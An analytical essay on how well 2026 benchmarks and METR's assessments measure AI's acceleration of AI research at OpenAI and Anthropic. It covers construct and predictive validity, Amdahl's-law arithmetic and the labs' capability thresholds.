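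In a September 2026 note, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that people can hand a task to an AI system without automating it, automate tasks without automating the process they belong to, and automate a process without speeding up progress. He was responding to an Anthropic chart estimating that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, under human supervision. Narayanan expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. The essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down, would stay with people and limit the pace. Benchmarks include only work that someone has specified, so they leave out this work between tasks.

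### From 41 bugs to research tasks in general

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability or by rewarding something else. OpenAI's debugging test deliberately leaves out most of research. It may also reward a model for never giving up the search for a cause, because every item has one that somebody found and wrote down. On a real project, an odd measurement may be due to chance, and the right decision may be to ignore it.

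OpenAI's figures suggest that research ability isn't a single quantity, so a score on one part of research may not predict performance on the missing parts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers the company's use of coding agents in its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents succeed without human help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users. Benchmarks built from these two kinds of task would give very different forecasts.

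These estimates also give some support to OpenAI's view that debugging is an early sign. Agents already monitor training runs well, and monitoring is a lot like debugging because it means reading logs for something odd without building anything.

### From single tasks to whole projects

Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each step right 78% of the time. If one mistake ruins the project and the steps are independent, the agent completes 8% of its projects. If it notices every mistake and can retry each failed step once, it completes 61%. Noticing mistakes therefore matters a great deal in a long project, but a test that ends when the agent hands in an explanation hardly measures this ability.

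OpenAI's estimated success rates fall as tasks get longer, though less steeply than this model predicts. In October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If an eight-hour task were two four-hour tasks in a row, a 46% success rate on each would give about 21% for the pair. Agents may be recovering from some of their mistakes, or the longer tasks may be easier hour for hour.

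Projects that last weeks require decisions that short tasks don't. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its June release, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The agents in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations made similar mistakes after their first ideas failed.

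### From faster projects to a faster laboratory

Even perfect automation of one stage has a limited effect if the other stages take as long as before. Say that a team spends 2 of every 10 working days on debugging, and a model takes over all of it at no cost in time. The same work now takes 8 days, so the team is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast. In general,

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share sped up ÷ how many times faster)

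| Share of the work sped up | How much faster that share goes | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Takes no time at all | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 |
| 90% | Takes no time at all | 10 |
| 99% | 10 times | 9.2 |

By Amdahl's law, if 90% of a 100-day project goes ten times as fast, the whole project takes 19 days, and the 10% that wasn't sped up takes more than half of that time.

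The rule can also be used to estimate how much a gain on the debugging test might speed up research. If debugging takes 20% of research time, and a model instantly eliminates a share of that time equal to the share of bugs it solves, GPT-5.6 Sol would make research 1.16 times as fast and GPT-6 Astra 1.18 times. The ten-point gain between them would speed up research by about 2%. The real effect could well be smaller, because the bugs a model misses tend to take longer, and people have to check its wrong explanations.

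A good reply to this arithmetic is that researchers change which experiments they run when some become quicker. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take one or two days, and that with AI's help they now test many more. In an invented example, a safe experiment takes 8 days plus 2 of debugging and yields 10 points of progress, while an ambitious one takes 8 days plus 12 of debugging and yields 16. The team chooses safe experiments because they give more progress per day (1 point against 0.8). If AI removes the debugging time, both kinds take 8 days, so the team switches to ambitious ones and makes 2 points of progress a day. That is twice its original rate, whereas it would have reached only 1.25 times that rate by staying with safe experiments.

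But more experiments need more GPUs. If the cluster is already full, an idea that is ready on Tuesday instead of Friday waits three days longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that came before the November one, describes researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, but says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those increases because research has many potential bottlenecks.

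### From this year's research to next year's

The 41 bugs come from a period when people still wrote much of OpenAI's research code. Future bugs will increasingly be in code that AI agents wrote and no person has read closely. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. A model might be unusually good at finding mistakes in AI-written code because it has seen so much of it, or unusually bad if it shares the misunderstanding that caused them, and its score on the 41 older bugs can't show which.

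Progress may also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. A model that doubles the pace of research this year could then speed it up less next year, even if it performs equally well on every task. A better model might more than make up for this, but a score on last year's problems measures neither effect.

### What companies and METR measured in 2026

Other evidence from 2026 comes from research inside the laboratories and does not depend on some of these assumptions. After its June review, METR reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). In November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal data. The table lists these alongside the two companies' own statements.

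| Account | Main evidence | Who controlled the evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5, June | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, plus an open-ended research task | METR ran the tests | Probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, with a few METR tests | Mostly Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary | Consistent with current trends, according to Anthropic |
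| OpenAI on its own research, September | Agent use, code and experiments | OpenAI | The company has an automated "research intern" |
| METR on Mythos 5.2, observations from September | One METR test in particular, a questionnaire and an interview | METR and Anthropic, which could edit the summary | A substantial step on verifiable tasks, but full automation unlikely |
| METR on Anthropic's research, November | Internal benchmark scores, computing, staffing and interviews | Anthropic supplied the data and could redact; METR controlled its conclusions | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast |
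| Anthropic's securities filing, November | Expected models and the overall rate of progress | Anthropic | Its acceleration threshold is met |

In June METR relied mainly on its own tests. By September it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the company it was evaluating, and used its tests as a complement. METR had found in June that even its 38 hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, which helps explain the change.

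METR's main test for Mythos 5.2 was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI's NanoGPT test has the same goal. The task resembles real work on training efficiency, and an agent can measure its own progress. But it is one training problem, so a strong result can't show how the model would do across research tasks. METR limited its claim to tasks with verifiable results.

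OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that it reached this goal by its September deadline and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI later estimated that in October, a month after the milestone, agents failed to complete about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. An assistant that fails that often can still be very useful, but someone has to check its work.

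In September OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ratio measures how long agents run, not what they discover or how productive researchers are. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless experiment raises the ratio as much as one that finds something in the same time.

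METR's November assessment comes closest to measuring a laboratory's actual pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

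The public part of its case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

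Most of the METR team still estimated a rate of about two, though figures as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed very roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index alone leaves room for a much smaller acceleration, and outsiders can't see how far the redacted evidence narrows the range. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

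### Working backwards from a doubling

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts.

Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from researchers' ideas. In the first section's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. She estimates algorithmic progress at 2.5 to 3 times its usual pace, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

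Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This estimate roughly matches informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work.

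That match is weak support. In Cotra's model, tripling the pace would take about 5 times the labour if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 times if it had a weight of 0.3. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. In May METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its wording, among other problems.

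A tenfold gain in labour is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, R&D would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, AI would also have to make nearly all of the remaining work much faster, or help researchers choose much better experiments. Either is possible, but we can't infer it from the share of work that a model leads.

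### Whether the thresholds were met

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply with this much uncertainty, because small choices in the analysis can put the result on either side.

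In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's capacity to accelerate the company's research was in line with current trends. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed in its November 9 system card for Mythos 5.2, a decision Mowshowitz disputed. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on how fast it was progressing as a whole and on the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had shown.

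The policy allows either observed or expected progress to count, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that Cotra was right about the present. METR has not settled the matter either. In its September review of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), METR asked whether AI would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether it had already done so during the model's development. But METR said the review was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

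A doubling would fall far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, which requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time. OpenAI's September and November reports measure activity and task success, but those measures alone cannot show whether the company is close to that pace.

### How well the benchmarks have predicted

Predictive validity is the extent to which a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. Checking it requires a good measure of that outcome. The best public measure of research speed so far is Anthropic's capabilities index, which consists of benchmark scores. If scores on a debugging test predicted changes in the index, they would partly be predicting scores on other benchmarks.

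OPQA, OpenAI's retired test of problems that had delayed major projects, looks like a clear failure as a predictor of whether AI would soon change research at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% in April 2026, no better than GPT-5 had done eight months earlier. But OpenAI later estimated that agents were already completing 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March, and by September it was reporting that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research.

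Some of OPQA's problems were unsolvable, but scores might have stayed near zero even if all of them had been solvable. Each problem had taken a team more than a day, whereas an AI assistant can save researchers a great deal of time on the short tasks that fill most days. OPQA measured whether a model could solve rare, very hard problems alone. Research can speed up well before models can do that, so OPQA may have been the wrong test for an early warning even if it measured a real ability. METR made a related objection in May, writing that Anthropic's February argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

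The comparison is also loose because METR's doubling concerns Anthropic, while OPQA tested only OpenAI's models. In addition, METR was more confident about AI's role in October 2026 than in late 2025, so the effect of AI on research may still have been modest in April.

OpenAI's debugging test has a better record. Its top score rose from about 50% in April to 68% in the summer and 78% in September, while the company's estimates of agents' success on real tasks roughly doubled. But three scores are too few to establish a relationship. If five generations of models showed a correlation of 0.8 between score and research speed, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.3 to 0.99. Anything else that grew over the same months, including spending on computing, would also correlate with the debugging score. Data from more laboratories would help, but only if they ran the same test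 and measured their research speed the same way.

Informed people who had access to the public benchmark scores did not foresee the acceleration either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen the first Mythos model as a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that view much harder to defend. People therefore failed to predict the acceleration partly because they lacked data that a better public benchmark would not have supplied.

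OpenAI's case for using debugging tests as an early warning holds up fairly well despite these problems. A rise from half the bugs to more than three-quarters is a reason to look closely at how researchers are using the model, even if nobody can convert the rise into a speedup. It is harder to get reassurance from such tests, because the model has to fail at something that matters. In late 2025 METR could still estimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon as between 75 and 350 minutes, and it judged the model a low-risk improvement. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR's March 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. For Mythos 5 in June, the tests gave no upper limit.

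Harder tasks can restore the limit for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would outgrow tasks four times as long (108 hours) in a little over seven months. Timing a skilled person on even one such task means paying them for nearly three working weeks.

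Developers could test the connection between scores and real research more directly with a randomised trial. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing which tasks they would do with AI and which without. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. The AI tools they used are long out of date, but the design would still work. OpenAI could randomly assign its next 100 research bugs to researchers with and without its newest model, and record how long each one takes to fix. Repeating this with each new model would show whether a higher score on the 41 old bugs goes with more time saved on new ones.
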